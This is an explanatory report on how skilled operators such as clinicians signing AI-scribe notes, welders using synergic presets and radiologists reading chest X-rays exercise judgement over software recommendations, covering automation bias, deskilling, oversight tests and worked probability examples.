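# Human Judgement in Skilled Work When Software Makes Recommendations

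## What it means for a person to remain in the loop

In a growing number of skilled jobs, a person starts from something that software has already produced. A welding machine supplies a voltage, an imaging program marks a suspicious patch on a scan, or a language model drafts a doctor's notes. In this report, the operator is the skilled person who receives this output and is responsible for the result. The output is a recommendation, whether it is a setting, a warning, a diagnosis or a draft, and the operator can accept, change or reject it. Engineers and lawmakers call this keeping a "human in the loop", and they rely on it to catch the software's mistakes. Most of the controlled research on whether it catches them comes from medicine. There is little research on welders, and findings about radiologists may not apply to them.

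An AI scribe is software that turns a recorded consultation into a draft clinical note, which the clinician reads, corrects and signs. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations, none involving a live patient, through three commercial scribes. In one consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, but immediately withdrew the idea and settled on a brace. Drafts from two of the products recorded the spica as applied. Two products also recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. During one such call, the clinician said aloud that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, and the draft still described the rash.

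A panel of AI models, told to reject any alleged error it defensibly could, still kept at least one in 31.3% of the 565 notes. That share depends heavily on how strict the checker is. In a sample of 115 notes, the panel flagged 27.8%, while one of the same models flagged 96.5% when given a lenient instruction.

Fox and colleagues did not measure what clinicians catch when they sign notes, although the usual reassurance is that a clinician signs every one. A clinician who reads "Thumb spica applied", remembers that it was a brace and corrects the line has exercised judgement. Signing the same line unread is formally the same decision but involves no judgement, and the next doctor to open the record cannot tell whether the signer read the note.

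### Approving, monitoring and reviewing

Signing each note is one way to involve a person. The Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), reserves "human in the loop" for this case, where the AI suggests and a person validates or corrects before anything happens. "Human on the loop" usually means the system runs by itself while a person monitors it and steps in when something looks wrong. The European Union's expert group on AI, whose definitions appear in *Human Agency and Oversight*, said that the ability to intervene in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable".

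A person can also review results in aggregate, which Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call systemic oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. The reviewer looks across many cases for a pattern, such as accuracy that drifts over months, and then retrains the system or changes how people use it. The paper's term "real-time oversight" covers both approval and monitoring. Because terminology varies, it is safer to ask what the person does than what the arrangement is called.

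Approval and monitoring differ in what happens if the person does nothing. A clinical note that needs approval stays unsigned, while an autopilot keeps flying the plane even if nobody is watching it. In practice, approval can easily turn into monitoring without any change in the rules. A clinician who signs every draft note unless something looks odd is no longer approving each note but monitoring them, though the system log will still record each signature as an approval.

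Reviewing many notes together can reveal problems that approving each note separately cannot. Fox and colleagues found that one of the three scribes repeatedly left out the working diagnosis that the clinician had just given the patient. This happened in 22 consultations, under both of that product's note templates, and the other two products did not produce the same cluster of errors. A clinician signing one note sees one missing line and perhaps types it in. Only somebody comparing many notes can see that the product's format is probably at fault. But this review comes too late for a patient whose doctor has already acted on a bad note. Under NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, users must therefore review and approve outputs before any further action, and the organisation must also run continuing audits of its documentation.

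### Which part of the work the software takes over

The three forms of involvement describe where the person enters the process, but not how much of the work the software has done by that point. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) is the standard reference for that. It divides a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. Software can take over each function to a different degree, so it makes little sense to ask how automated a job is overall.

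The degrees of automation for choosing an action form a ten-step scale. At the first step the computer offers no help. Further up it narrows the options to a few, then suggests one. At the fifth step it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at the sixth it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At the tenth it decides and acts alone and ignores the person. The boundary between approving and monitoring therefore falls between steps five and six. Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model as a design tool. A designer would pick a level for each function, consider how that level affects the operator's workload, awareness and skill, and then weigh how reliable the software is and how serious the consequences of its errors would be.

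Going by the list in the NHS England guidance, a scribe can be involved in all four functions. It captures speech (gathering), summarises it and attaches clinical codes (analysis), sometimes suggests a referral (choice), and enters text into the health record (carrying out). The clinician controls the last of these by signing. The spica error happened earlier, when the summary kept the proposal and left out the retraction, though the transcript contained both. A person can thus have full formal control over a decision based on information that software has already processed, and may have no particular reason to check the original.

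Other tools divide the work differently. A welding machine that sets its own voltage after the welder picks a wire feed speed takes over part of the choosing but leaves nearly all the looking to the welder, who can still see and hear the arc.

Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that models like this one may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions can fail to match what people observe in real operations. That is a good reason not to infer an operator's behaviour from the model, but its four functions are still useful for describing what a given tool does.

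### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks, is the classic argument that doing less of the work does not leave a person with more attention for the difficult parts. By an irony, Bainbridge meant a result opposite to the one expected. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, still use the word in her sense, for a solution that makes its problem worse.

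She argues that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate everything possible, leaving the operator with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Nobody chose these tasks to make up a sensible job. Broadly, the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system is harder than controlling the process by hand all along. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the output oscillate around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may now perform like an inexperienced one. Knowledge of the process deteriorates too, because people recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing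 what happens. When an operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, and unusual conditions require more skill than average. Even an operator who has kept every skill needs time to get the feel of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to do this, but someone who must step in at once doesn't have that time.

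The loss Bainbridge described is commonly called deskilling, which happens when a person loses an ability through using a tool that does the task. Bainbridge herself applied "deskilled" to the job, which loses status when only monitoring remains. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation could not be expected to have. Never acquiring the ability in the first place is called never-skilling.

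Bainbridge thought monitoring was the worse half of the job, though it looks like the easy one. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers "without noticing what they are". Bainbridge also called monitoring "an impossible task" when management has installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, since the operator then has no basis for judging that one of its decisions is wrong.

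These points apply to a signed note to different degrees. The last applies poorly, because hospitals buy scribes to save typing, and the clinician, who took part in the consultation, is well placed to judge the draft. The point about the log applies almost unchanged, since people can also sign a note without taking in what it says. The point about practice falls in between. Writing a note is partly a way of thinking a case through, so a clinician who stops doing it may lose something, but Bainbridge's evidence came from control rooms and cannot settle that. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the American aviation regulator's design standard, applies similar reasoning in its rule that designers should keep users in an active role, because less involvement may reduce their understanding and skill.

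### Names for what goes wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated recommendation more weight than its reliability and the other evidence justify. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) quotes an earlier definition, in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This bias can lead to commission errors, in which someone acts on a wrong recommendation, as when a clinician signs the line about the spica. It can also lead to omission errors, in which someone misses a problem because the software did not point it out.

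Studies of scribes use "omission" differently, to mean a fact that the draft leaves out. If a draft leaves out the patient's allergy and the clinician doesn't notice, the scribe's omission has led to an omission error by the clinician.

An override is any decision that departs from the recommendation, whether the operator or the software was right. An operator can do harm by overriding a correct recommendation.

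### A test of meaningful judgement

With the European Union's AI Act in view, Sterz and colleagues proposed four conditions for effective human oversight. The person needs causal power, meaning that their actions can change the outcome. They need epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and know what to do about it. They need self-control, including the ability to keep their attention on a dull task. They also need fitting intentions, meaning that they must want to prevent the harm. Under causal power, the researchers warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that by default disregards what the person does.

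Gaube and colleagues turn these conditions into more practical questions about information, skill, authority and the effort an intervention takes. They also add a different kind of criterion, one that can be checked, which is that oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. They use the phrase "illusion of human control" for cases where people have the responsibility but lack the means to prevent harm.

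Put together, these ideas give a working test with five parts:

1. Independent evidence: can the operator learn about the case from anything other than the recommendation?
2. Competence: does the operator know enough to recognise a wrong recommendation and reach a better answer?
3. Time: can the operator look and think at the pace at which the job really runs?
4. Authority: if the operator rejects the recommendation, does the rejection stick?
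5. Effect: when the software is wrong, does the operator's involvement measurably improve the result?

The five-part test has no separate item for intentions, partly because they are hard to inspect. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the same four conditions, concedes that designers may be unable to stop a person with bad intentions from overseeing badly, though they can make the work more motivating. An operator who has every opportunity but does not care will fail the test on effect.

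The fifth part looks only at cases where the software is wrong, because those are the only cases in which the operator can improve on it. If a tool is right 98 times in 100, an operator who approves everything is also right 98 times in 100, and looks excellent. Applying this part therefore takes a series of decisions, not a single sign-off, and some way of finding out which recommendations were bad.

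In the spica case, the clinician's authority is the easiest part to establish, at least on paper. The clinician can edit the draft, and NHS England wants staff training to reinforce the responsibility to do so. Some clinicians do make corrections. HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026) describes how a psychotherapist in California and colleagues end up correcting the scribe's notes. Competence is hardly in doubt either, since any clinician who can order a brace knows that it is not a spica.

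The clinician's evidence for checking the record is less secure than it looks. Having been present at the consultation is an advantage over Bainbridge's operator, but memory of one consultation among many fades by the end of a clinic. NHS England advises buyers to ask the supplier whether users can go back to the transcript. Sometimes someone other than the clinician has the independent evidence. According to Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk*, patients in England have been catching serious errors in their own records. In one reported case, a tool changed a scan result of "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a particular kind of nerve damage, into a finding of demyelination.

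Whether AI scribes save clinicians time is doubtful. Rebecca Andrews, a physician quoted in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, said that the time saved on writing had gone into reviewing. In one case she described, a patient said she could perhaps eat more meat for protein, and the scribe inferred that she was vegetarian. Errors like this make review slow because nothing in the note looks wrong, so the clinician has to compare it with what the patient said. A clinic that uses the saved minutes for more appointments takes away the time needed for this check.

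The effect of clinicians' review is not yet known for these three products. The scribe company Abridge said in a statement to KFF Health News, printed by HealthDay, that it monitors clinicians' edits. This is worth doing, but edits show only the errors that clinicians caught, not those they missed and signed. To count the missed errors, someone would have to compare the clinician's finished note with the transcript, as Fox and colleagues did with the drafts.

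## What the software supplies: weld settings, warnings, diagnoses and drafts

A weld setting is one of the simplest recommendations that software makes, since it is little more than a wire speed and a voltage. The operator still has a lot to watch and listen for. In MIG welding, which engineers also call gas metal arc welding, the welder holds a gun, or torch, that feeds a thin wire towards the joint. An electric arc melts the tip of the wire and the edges of the metal, while gas from the gun keeps the air away. Welders call the molten metal the pool, and it hardens behind the arc into a strip called the bead.

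### What the machine sets and what the hand sets

Wire feed speed is the rate at which wire leaves the gun. On the usual kind of MIG machine, which holds the voltage constant, feeding the wire faster also raises the current. More metal then goes into the joint, and the arc melts deeper into the plates. Welders call this depth penetration. An article in Modern Steel Construction (1997) explains that a higher voltage gives a longer arc and a wider bead.

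Travel speed is how fast the welder moves the gun along the joint. The heat that goes into each millimetre of weld is proportional to the current times the voltage, divided by the travel speed. At 160 amps and 20 volts, the arc draws 3,200 joules a second. Ignoring losses, a welder moving at 8 millimetres a second therefore puts about 400 joules into each millimetre, and one moving at 4 millimetres a second puts in 800 at the same machine settings. Even so, the weld can penetrate less deeply at very low speeds, because the arc strikes a thick layer of liquid metal instead of the plate.

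The welder controls the torch angle, which affects where the heat goes and how well the gas covers the pool. EWM's *Welding Dictionary MIG MAG*, a manufacturer's guide, recommends a tilt of 10 to 20 degrees and warns that too much tilt can draw air into the gas and cause faults. The welder also controls the stick-out, the length of wire between the torch's contact tip and the arc. An ordinary machine supplies only the wire speed and the voltage.

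### From the printed chart to the synergic line

Miller's *Guidelines For Gas Metal Arc Welding (GMAW)* (2012), a handbook from another manufacturer, shows how a welder can work out those two numbers from a chart. The welder allows one amp for every thousandth of an inch of metal, so a plate an eighth of an inch thick (about 3 mm) needs 125 amps. The welder then multiplies the amps by a figure for the wire size to get the wire feed speed. For a 0.035-inch wire, the figure is 1.6 inches per minute per amp, which gives 200 inches per minute. Voltage has no formula, so the welder finds the low setting at which the wire stubs into the work and the high setting at which the arc becomes unstable, and picks a value midway between them. The handbook calls the results "guidelines only" and tells the welder to make test welds.

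Manufacturers later moved such charts into software. In *The secret behind those preset weld parameters on your power source*, a reader asked Meyer and Koltz (2022) whether a general guideline exists for settings based on material and thickness. Their short answer was no, because the right setting also depends on the joint, the welding position, how well the parts fit together, the welder's skill and other factors. The presets on small machines come from records of earlier successful welds. They were writing about equipment for hobbyists and light repair work, whose users often have little training and no welding code to satisfy, but industrial machines now work in much the same way.

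The software stores a curve, called a synergic line, that pairs each wire speed with a voltage. According to Weco (2018), a manufacturer whose manual describes the procedure, the welder enters the material, the wire diameter and the gas, and then sets just one of three values: wire speed, current or the thickness of the workpiece. The machine sets the voltage and adjusts several secondary values. If the welder turns up the wire speed, the voltage follows along the curve. (TWI's *What is Synergic MIG/MAG welding and what are its advantages?*, from a British welding research organisation, keeps the word for a form of pulsed welding, but manufacturers use it for ordinary MIG welding too.)

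Software that supplies weld settings saves work, since voltage and wire speed interact and beginners struggle to get both right. It also removes the step in which welders deliberately learned what too little and too much voltage look like.

The welder can still correct the voltage with a control called trim. The manufacturer's guide *Synergic MIG Welding* (ESAB, 2023) gives the usual trim range as plus or minus 2 to 5 volts, in steps of 0.1 volts. Raising the voltage makes the bead flatter and wider, while lowering it makes the bead narrower and more rounded, with more concentrated penetration.

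The setting contains two predictions. The first is that the voltage suits the wire speed, which depends largely on the wire and the gas. The second is that the wire speed suits the piece of metal, which depends on everything in Meyer and Koltz's list. Trim corrects only the first. A welder who thinks the second is wrong has to turn the main dial, even if the displayed thickness then no longer matches the plate.

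### When the setting stops fitting the joint

According to Weco's manual, the company's engineers created its curves for a fillet weld, which fills the corner between two plates. They assumed a horizontal-vertical position, where one plate lies flat and the other stands on it, and a distance of 10 mm from torch to workpiece. These details are helpful, but a welder who has never opened the manual is unlikely to know them.

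Suppose the welder now has to run the same size of weld up a vertical corner. EWM's guide values show how much the setting has to change. For a weld with a throat of 10 mm (its thickness through the middle), made with 1.2 mm wire, the guide gives these figures:

| | Horizontal-vertical | Vertical, moving upwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wire feed speed | 9.5 m/min | 4.2 m/min |
| Current | 300 A | 165 A |
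| Voltage | 29 V | 19 V |
| Passes | 3 | 2 |

The vertical weld uses little more than a third of the electrical power. At the higher setting, metal crosses the arc as a spray of fine droplets and forms a large, hot pool, and on a vertical joint gravity pulls that pool downwards. Trimming the voltage by 5 volts would not bring it down from 29 to 19, and far too much wire would still be going in. The welder has to turn down the wire speed, which brings the voltage down with it. The curve may then work quite well, because the mistake was in the starting point on it.

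A change in stick-out is harder to notice. If a tight corner forces the welder to hold the gun further back, the current passes through a longer piece of wire, which has more resistance. The current and penetration both fall, even though the wire speed and voltage settings haven't changed. A constant-voltage machine tends to keep the arc length stable, so the arc may look and sound much the same while the weld gets shallower. EWM sells a process that adjusts the wire feed to keep penetration constant, which suggests that ordinary machines do not.

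Sound is often the quickest sign of a bad setting. According to EWM, a backfiring noise suggests that the arc is too short, and a hiss suggests that it is too long. The right sound depends on how the metal crosses the arc. At low power the wire touches the pool many times a second, and Miller compares the noise to frying bacon. A spray arc hums or buzzes. The welder also watches the pool for liquid metal running ahead of the arc, which can keep the weld from fusing with the plate beneath. A good bead is uniform, with little spatter and no metal lapping over the plate at its edges.

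A welder can't identify the cause from any of these signs alone. Miller lists six possible causes of heavy spatter: too much wire speed, too much voltage, too long a stick-out, dirty metal, dirty wire and too little gas at the arc. Only the first two are settings on the panel. A welder who adjusts the trim every time the weld spatters will sometimes change a correct voltage when the problem is a greasy plate.

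Lenat, Cheminat and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Welding Robotization via Operator Skill Identification, Modeling, and Human-Machine Collaboration*, counted around sixty variables that can affect the weld bead or the welder. They note that the weld pool is perhaps the only thing a welder sees while working, and that some welders seem to guide their work by sound. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning welders can't fully state it, so the researchers plan to record welders' movements and then ask them to explain their choices. The paper describes the set-up for these experiments and does not yet show which cues good welders rely on.

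The welder does better than most operators on the first part of the previous section's test, which is independent evidence. But a weld can look sound on the surface when the metal underneath has not fused, and somebody has to bend or cut a sample or inspect the joint with special equipment to find out.

### How a written procedure limits the welder

Welders on a bridge or a pressure vessel must work to a welding procedure specification (WPS), not just to what they see and hear. The WPS fixes the process, wire, gas, current or wire speed, voltage, travel speed and other conditions for a particular weld. TWI's *Welding procedure* describes the usual way to produce one. The manufacturer drafts a preliminary procedure, and a competent welder uses it to make a test piece. If the piece passes mechanical and other tests and an examiner approves the record, the manufacturer writes the final procedure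 from that record. Some conditions are "essential variables", and changing one beyond its limits requires a new test.

Welders take a separate test, which shows that they can follow a procedure but not necessarily that they understand it. Modern Steel Construction says that engineers and technicians must choose the values, that this "cannot be left to the welders", and that a welder may not know why any particular value is there. This casts doubt on the idea that welders can act as a check on the settings. A welder who does not know why the voltage is set to 24 can confirm the setting but will find it hard to tell whether 24 is the wrong value.

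There are still good reasons for the strictness. Because a bead's appearance reveals so little, the American Institute of Steel Construction's *Welding Procedure Specification (WPS)* describes strict adherence to an approved procedure, with monitoring during the work, as a better assurance of quality than cosmetic inspection afterwards. The procedure can also protect the welder from a bad preset. If someone has tested the vertical joint and recorded its range, the welder can see that a synergic setting meant for a horizontal joint falls outside it.

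How far a welder may adjust the trim control depends more on the governing document than on the machine. In *D1.1 WPS GMAW Question* (eekpod, 2008), an American Welding Society forum thread about procedures under D1.1, the society's code for structural steel, one reply said that voltage may vary by 7% either way before a new procedure is necessary. At 24 volts that is about 1.7 volts, less than even the narrowest trim range that ESAB mentions. A rule from NAVSEA, the US Navy's ship systems command, allows 25% for some kinds of welding, or 6 volts in the same example, provided that the way the metal crosses the arc does not change. Some ESAB machines can enforce such limits by locking settings outside the procedure's range.

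eekpod's actual question shows how a convenient display can make checking harder. The shop's machines had preset programs. The welder chose a program number, a wire speed and a trim value, and those were the values on the front panel. The code wanted a voltage, which appeared for only five seconds after each weld. eekpod asked whether the procedure could simply list the numbers that the welder would see. One reply said no. Another saw nothing wrong with a program number if an inspector could confirm the machine model and software version, but warned that the manufacturer would probably not disclose what the program did. In the end eekpod planned a separate sheet for the welders, while admitting that it might not fully comply with the code.

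A procedure can also leave out something that matters. In *AWS D1.1_2010-Table 4.5 #17*, an experienced user of the same forum replied to a question from Nalla (2016) and complained that the code did not treat stick-out as an essential variable, although it changes the current. A welder with the wrong stick-out can adjust the wire speed until the current reads correctly and still have a poor weld. This user often taped over the current display so that welders would set the machine by wire speed. These are forum users' opinions, not research findings, but these users had to apply the rules in a shop.

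Following a weld procedure exactly does not guarantee a good weld if the procedure's values are wrong. Modern Steel Construction gives the deliberately extreme example of a procedure that specifies 800 amps for a small weld on steel three-eighths of an inch thick. The procedure meets every condition for being "prequalified", which means it needs no test weld, but the current is unsuitable for that wire and plate. A welder who sees this should stop and call the engineer. Lowering the current without permission would violate the procedure, even though the welder would be right that it was too high.

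### Systems that watch the pool

Unlike a synergic line, newer systems measure the joint, so they take over some of the watching that earlier machines left to the welder. *AI-driven autonomous adaptative feedback welding machine* (von Querfurth, Belhout and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for TIG welding, in which the filler wire enters the arc from the side. The team worked on nuclear repairs, where a skilled person normally watches the weld pool throughout and corrects the wire whenever it drifts.

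Their system uses two neural networks. The first labels each pixel of a camera image as a feature such as pool, finished weld, wire or electrode, so that software can measure distances such as the gap between wire and electrode. The researchers compared its labels with a human's by dividing the area where the two overlap by the total area they cover together, so a score of 1 means perfect agreement. It averaged 0.94 for the wire and 0.78 for the pool. The pool score was lower partly because the people labelling the images could not always tell from one image where the pool ended.

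The second network predicts the shape of the next bead from the welding settings, the electrode's position and a laser scan of the groove. Even very experienced welders find this shape hard to predict when they fill a groove in many passes. The training data came from 83 passes, all in machined grooves of one general shape, and the researchers kept the base material and several other conditions constant. The prediction may not hold outside these conditions, which are the equivalent of Weco's horizontal fillet and 10 mm distance.

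*The Use of AI in Welding* (Tatman, 2026) shows how the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body that worked on the same system, uses such predictions. The operator sets limits for wire speed, travel speed, current and voltage, along with the size of the finished weld. The software tries many combinations within those limits, predicts and scores the bead each would produce, and uses the best combination for the next pass. During the weld, it also examines the shape of the pool. If the shape suggests that the new metal is not fusing with the layer below, the software automatically lowers the travel speed and the wire speed.

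The operator therefore now makes the decision before the weld starts. With a synergic machine, the welder accepts a setting by pulling the trigger and can respond to the pool a second later. With the adaptive system, the operator accepts each correction by not intervening, which is monitoring in the sense of the previous section. This arrangement is plainly better in some places. Tatman lists a deployment, planned for 2025, to seal canisters of radioactive caesium and strontium at the Hanford site in Washington State, where nobody should stand close enough to watch the pool. The slides give no results from it. According to the slides, each new application also needs a person to label more than 1,000 images by hand, so the system is still some way from handling any joint it is given.

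The American Welding Society's *Physical AI* (2026) describes collaborative robots for ordinary workshops. These robots work alongside people, and their software suggests voltage, wire speed and travel speed based on hundreds of earlier installations. Other products adjust the torch angle or plan the robot's path. One developer compares the software to an apprentice who has already seen a few jobs, and says a person still has to check the weld afterwards. A robot company's marketing director wrote the article, which gives no figures on how often the suggestions are wrong.

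### What factory operators say about such assistants

*Factory Operators' Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing* (Kernan Freire, He and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of how people on a factory floor regard software advice, based on work in detergent production. The researchers spent two years trying out voice assistants and chatbots at two factories and collected 251 comments from 40 operators, managers and technicians. The assistants mostly retrieved instructions and earlier solutions to problems. One version also recommended running the line faster or slower, with a one-sentence explanation based on the weight of the last canister and the highest speed on record for that product.

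Many participants liked being able to look up what had worked last time, and they generally expected beginners to benefit most. They disagreed about speed settings. Managers wanted every shift to follow a single best practice. One operator objected that crews always adjust to the product and the state of the line, and that some detergents have to run slower because they foam. Another wanted to know how colleagues managed to run faster. The first operator's objection resembles the welder's problem with a vertical joint, because a setting that is best on average can be wrong for a particular job. The software's speed settings could still be useful, because some operators did not know what speeds their colleagues were reaching.

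Operators were more willing to take advice when the line had stopped than when they were tuning a running line. They also worried about outdated information, and one said the current written instructions dated from 2003 or 2004. Some objected to the monitoring that came with the assistant. One operator refused to take part because of the tracking cameras, and somebody put a sticker over a lens.

Most participants in the later phases used the assistant for only 15 to 30 minutes, and the researchers recorded what people thought of it. They did not test whether anyone followed bad advice.

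Very little controlled research has examined whether welders defer to their machines. In their master's thesis, *Optimising Welding Machine HMIs*, Lind and Lundberg (2024) tested screen designs for an industrial welding machine with users. They recommended clear navigation and suitable permission levels, but say their guidelines still need testing in real work. The other welding sources describe machines, rules or plans for experiments, and none reports giving welders a wrong setting and counting how many used it. Such an experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could give welders a preset meant for a horizontal joint, ask for a vertical one, and compare their welds with those of welders who had no preset. Without such results, any claim that welders do or don't defer to their machines is an inference from other trades.

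### The clinical forms, and how they compare

The experiments come from medicine, where software makes recommendations in different forms, and a finding about one form may not apply to another. An interruptive alert is a message that stops a clinician in the middle of a task, for example when a new prescription may interact with a drug the patient already takes. Computer-aided detection marks suspicious areas in an image. During a colonoscopy (a camera examination of the bowel), it can draw a box around a possible growth on the live video. Diagnostic software may offer a ranked list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Software can also draft a chart note, as the scribe in the previous section does.

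| Form | Evidence still in view | Cost of checking | What accepting requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synergic weld setting | Pool, sound and bead, but not the fusion inside | Low for a trial bead, higher to cut or bend it | Pulling the trigger |
| Adaptive weld correction | Camera picture and finished bead | High, because the corrections come during the weld | Doing nothing |
| Interruptive alert | The patient's record, sometimes hidden behind the message | Low if the clinician knows the patient, otherwise a search of the record | Changing or cancelling the order |
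| Box on a live image | The whole image, marked and unmarked | Seconds for a marked spot, a full search for the rest | Stopping to examine the spot |
| Ranked diagnoses | The patient, the history and the test results | Further questions, examination or tests | Choosing a condition and acting on it |
| Drafted chart note | Memory, and the transcript if the clinic keeps it | Comparing the note with what people said | Signing |

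The last column matters because it shows what a tired or hurried operator will do by default. The same inattention causes commission errors when a clinician signs draft notes without reading them, and missed warnings when the clinician closes alerts without reading them. If clinicians are reading neither, a hospital that measures only how often they agree with the software could wrongly conclude that they trust the scribe too much and the alerts too little.

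The forms also differ in how easily a doctor can check them against the evidence. A box sits on top of the image, so a doctor who doubts it can look at the same patch of bowel. A note replaces the conversation, which is over by the time the doctor reads it. A ranked list falls between these. The doctor can still examine the patient, but the list affects which questions seem worth asking, and a condition missing from it may never come up.

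A doctor can quickly check an area that the software has marked on an image, but if the software marks nothing, the doctor can confirm that nothing is there only by searching the whole image, as they would have done without the software. Much the same is true when a drug alert fails to appear or a weld monitor gives no warning.

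## When a person and a recommendation together beat either alone

An operator who checks the software's recommendations can correct wrong ones but can also replace right ones with wrong ones, so the value of the check depends on how often each happens.

Let a be the probability that the software is right. When it is right, the operator keeps its answer with probability f. When it is wrong, the operator reaches the right answer with probability c. The two together are then right with probability

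a·f + (1 − a)·c

Suppose the software is right 90% of the time, and the operator keeps 95% of its right answers and corrects 40% of its wrong ones. In 1,000 cases, the software gets 900 right. The operator keeps 855 of those and wrongly changes the other 45, but corrects 40 of the software's 100 wrong answers. Together they get 895 right, five fewer than the software alone.

The operator breaks even when they rescue as many cases as they spoil, so (1 − a)·c = a·(1 − f). Solving for c gives a(1 − f)/(1 − a), which is 0.45 in this example. The table holds f at 0.95 and c at 0.40 and varies only the software.

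| Software alone | Software and operator | c needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78.5% | 0.12 |
| 90% | 89.5% | 0.45 |
| 99% | 94.45% | 4.95 |

In the last row no value of c is high enough, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Even an operator who corrected every error would bring the total only to 95.05%, because rejecting one right answer in twenty adds far more errors than the software made. An operator who corrects 40% of such software's errors must reject fewer than about one in 250 of its right answers to improve on it.

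The formula assumes that each case has one right answer, that all errors are equally serious, and that f and c stay the same as the software improves. The last assumption is doubtful, since people may check a more reliable tool less carefully. The formula also compares the pair only with the software. Complementarity means that the pair does better than either alone, so the pair must also beat the unaided operator.

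In manual welding, the software cannot do the job alone, so the nearest equivalent to that is a welder who uses the machine's preset unchanged. Comparing this with a welder who adjusts the preset shows whether the adjustments improve more welds than they spoil.

### Two readings of the same weld

Operators can do better than accepting or rejecting recommendations at a fixed rate if they weigh each one against their own judgement. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how. Suppose one weld in ten has a hidden fault, so the odds of a fault are 1 to 9. An inspector studying X-ray images flags 80% of the faulty welds and 10% of the sound ones. The inspector's flag is eight times as likely on a faulty weld as on a sound one, so it multiplies the odds of a fault by eight, to 8 to 9, or a 47% chance. The software flags 90% of the faulty welds and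 10% of the sound ones, so its flag multiplies the odds by nine. If both flag the same weld, the odds of a fault are 8 to 1, or an 89% chance.

If the inspector thinks the weld is sound but the software flags it, the same method gives an 18% chance of a fault. Whether to repair the weld depends on the cost of each mistake. If missing a fault costs ten times as much as a needless repair, the inspector should repair any weld with more than a one in eleven (about 9%) chance of a fault, including this one, even though it is probably sound.

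These figures assume that the inspector's mistakes are unrelated to the software's, both among faulty welds and among sound ones. But both are looking at the same image, and a misleading shadow may fool both. Suppose that, of the welds the inspector flags, the software also flags 60% of the sound ones and 95% of the faulty ones. Its overall rates can still be 90% and 10%. Its agreement now multiplies the odds of a fault by only 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, and the chance of a fault when both flag the weld drops from 89% to 58%. If the software always made the same mistakes as the inspector, its agreement would add nothing. Its disagreement, however, is stronger evidence than before. When only the software flags the weld, the chance of a fault is now 28% instead of 18%.

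In the best experiment on the question, skilled people did not combine opinions this way. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients, with and without an AI's predictions and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI dates from 2019 and used only the X-ray. The researchers treated the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer, so "accurate" here means close to that opinion.

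The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.85, and a statistical combination of its predictions with the radiologists' own readings scored 0.88. But when the radiologists saw the predictions, they moved their estimates towards them without becoming more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

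Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to two mistakes. They modelled the log odds of each radiologist's final estimate as a weighted sum of the AI's evidence and the radiologist's own. Bayes' rule gives both a weight of 1, provided that the AI's evidence counts only for what it adds to the radiologist's knowledge. In the model that fitted best, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own 0.88. The researchers call this automation neglect, the reverse of automation bias. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it came from the X-ray they had just read.

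Giving the AI too little weight cannot by itself make a decision worse, because the radiologist still moves in the right direction, but not far enough. Double-counting evidence that the radiologist and the AI both used can move the estimate the wrong way. For example, an AI prediction of 30% may be high for a rare condition, so a radiologist who treats it as new evidence becomes more worried, even though it might be a reason to worry less given what the radiologist has already seen in the image. In the experiment, AI predictions between 20% and 60% on average raised the radiologists' estimates when they should have lowered them.

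Nobody has estimated these weights for weld inspectors, but putting them into the weld example shows where the trouble would lie:

| Chance of a fault | Both flag the weld | Only the software flags it |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, unrelated errors | 89% | 18% |
| Bayes' rule, shared errors | 58% | 28% |
| Inspector using the radiologists' weights | 61% | 6% |

When both flag the weld, the two mistakes nearly cancel and the inspector's estimate is about right. The second opinion is most useful when they disagree, but this inspector largely ignores it then, estimating a 6% chance of a fault when the actual chance is 28%. Because a repair is justified only above one in eleven, the inspector passes a weld that should be repaired.

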